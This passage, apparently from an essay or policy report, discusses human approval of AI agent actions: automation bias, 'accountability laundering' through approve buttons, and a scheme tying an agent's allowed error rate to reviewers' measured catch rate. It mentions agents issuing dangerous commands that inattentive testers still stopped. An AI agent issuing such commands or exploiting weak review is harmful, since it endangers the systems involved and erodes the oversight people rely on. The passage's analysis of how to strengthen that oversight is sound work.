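Weak review may do harm beyond missing errors. A company can deploy an agent it knows is unreliable by adding an "approve" button that makes the arrangement look safe. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a talk in which the researcher Kate Crawford used that phrase for companies that blame an algorithm when something goes wrong. An approval step also lets the company blame the employee who clicked the button. The AEPD's warning about blaming supervisors for design faults applies here.

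European lawmakers were aware of automation bias, which the AI Act mentions explicitly (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). But awareness may not be enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study knew that their AI could discriminate and still followed it as often as the fair one.

Companies still have reasons to keep human approval. Even the inattentive testers stopped 143 dangerous commands, and a reviewer may know something about a case that the agent cannot find out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews believed this knowledge was their main contribution, although the experiment gave them no such information to use. Despite its evidence in favour of automation, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

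The best way to meet the objection is to make the agent's permitted error rate depend on the reviewers' measured performance. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 files a year and will tolerate an average of one misdirected file. If its reviewers catch 80% of the errors planted to test them, the agent may get at most 0.5% of files wrong before review. If they catch 20%, the limit is 0.125%. A shop that has never measured its reviewers should assume they catch nothing, which sets the limit at 0.1%.
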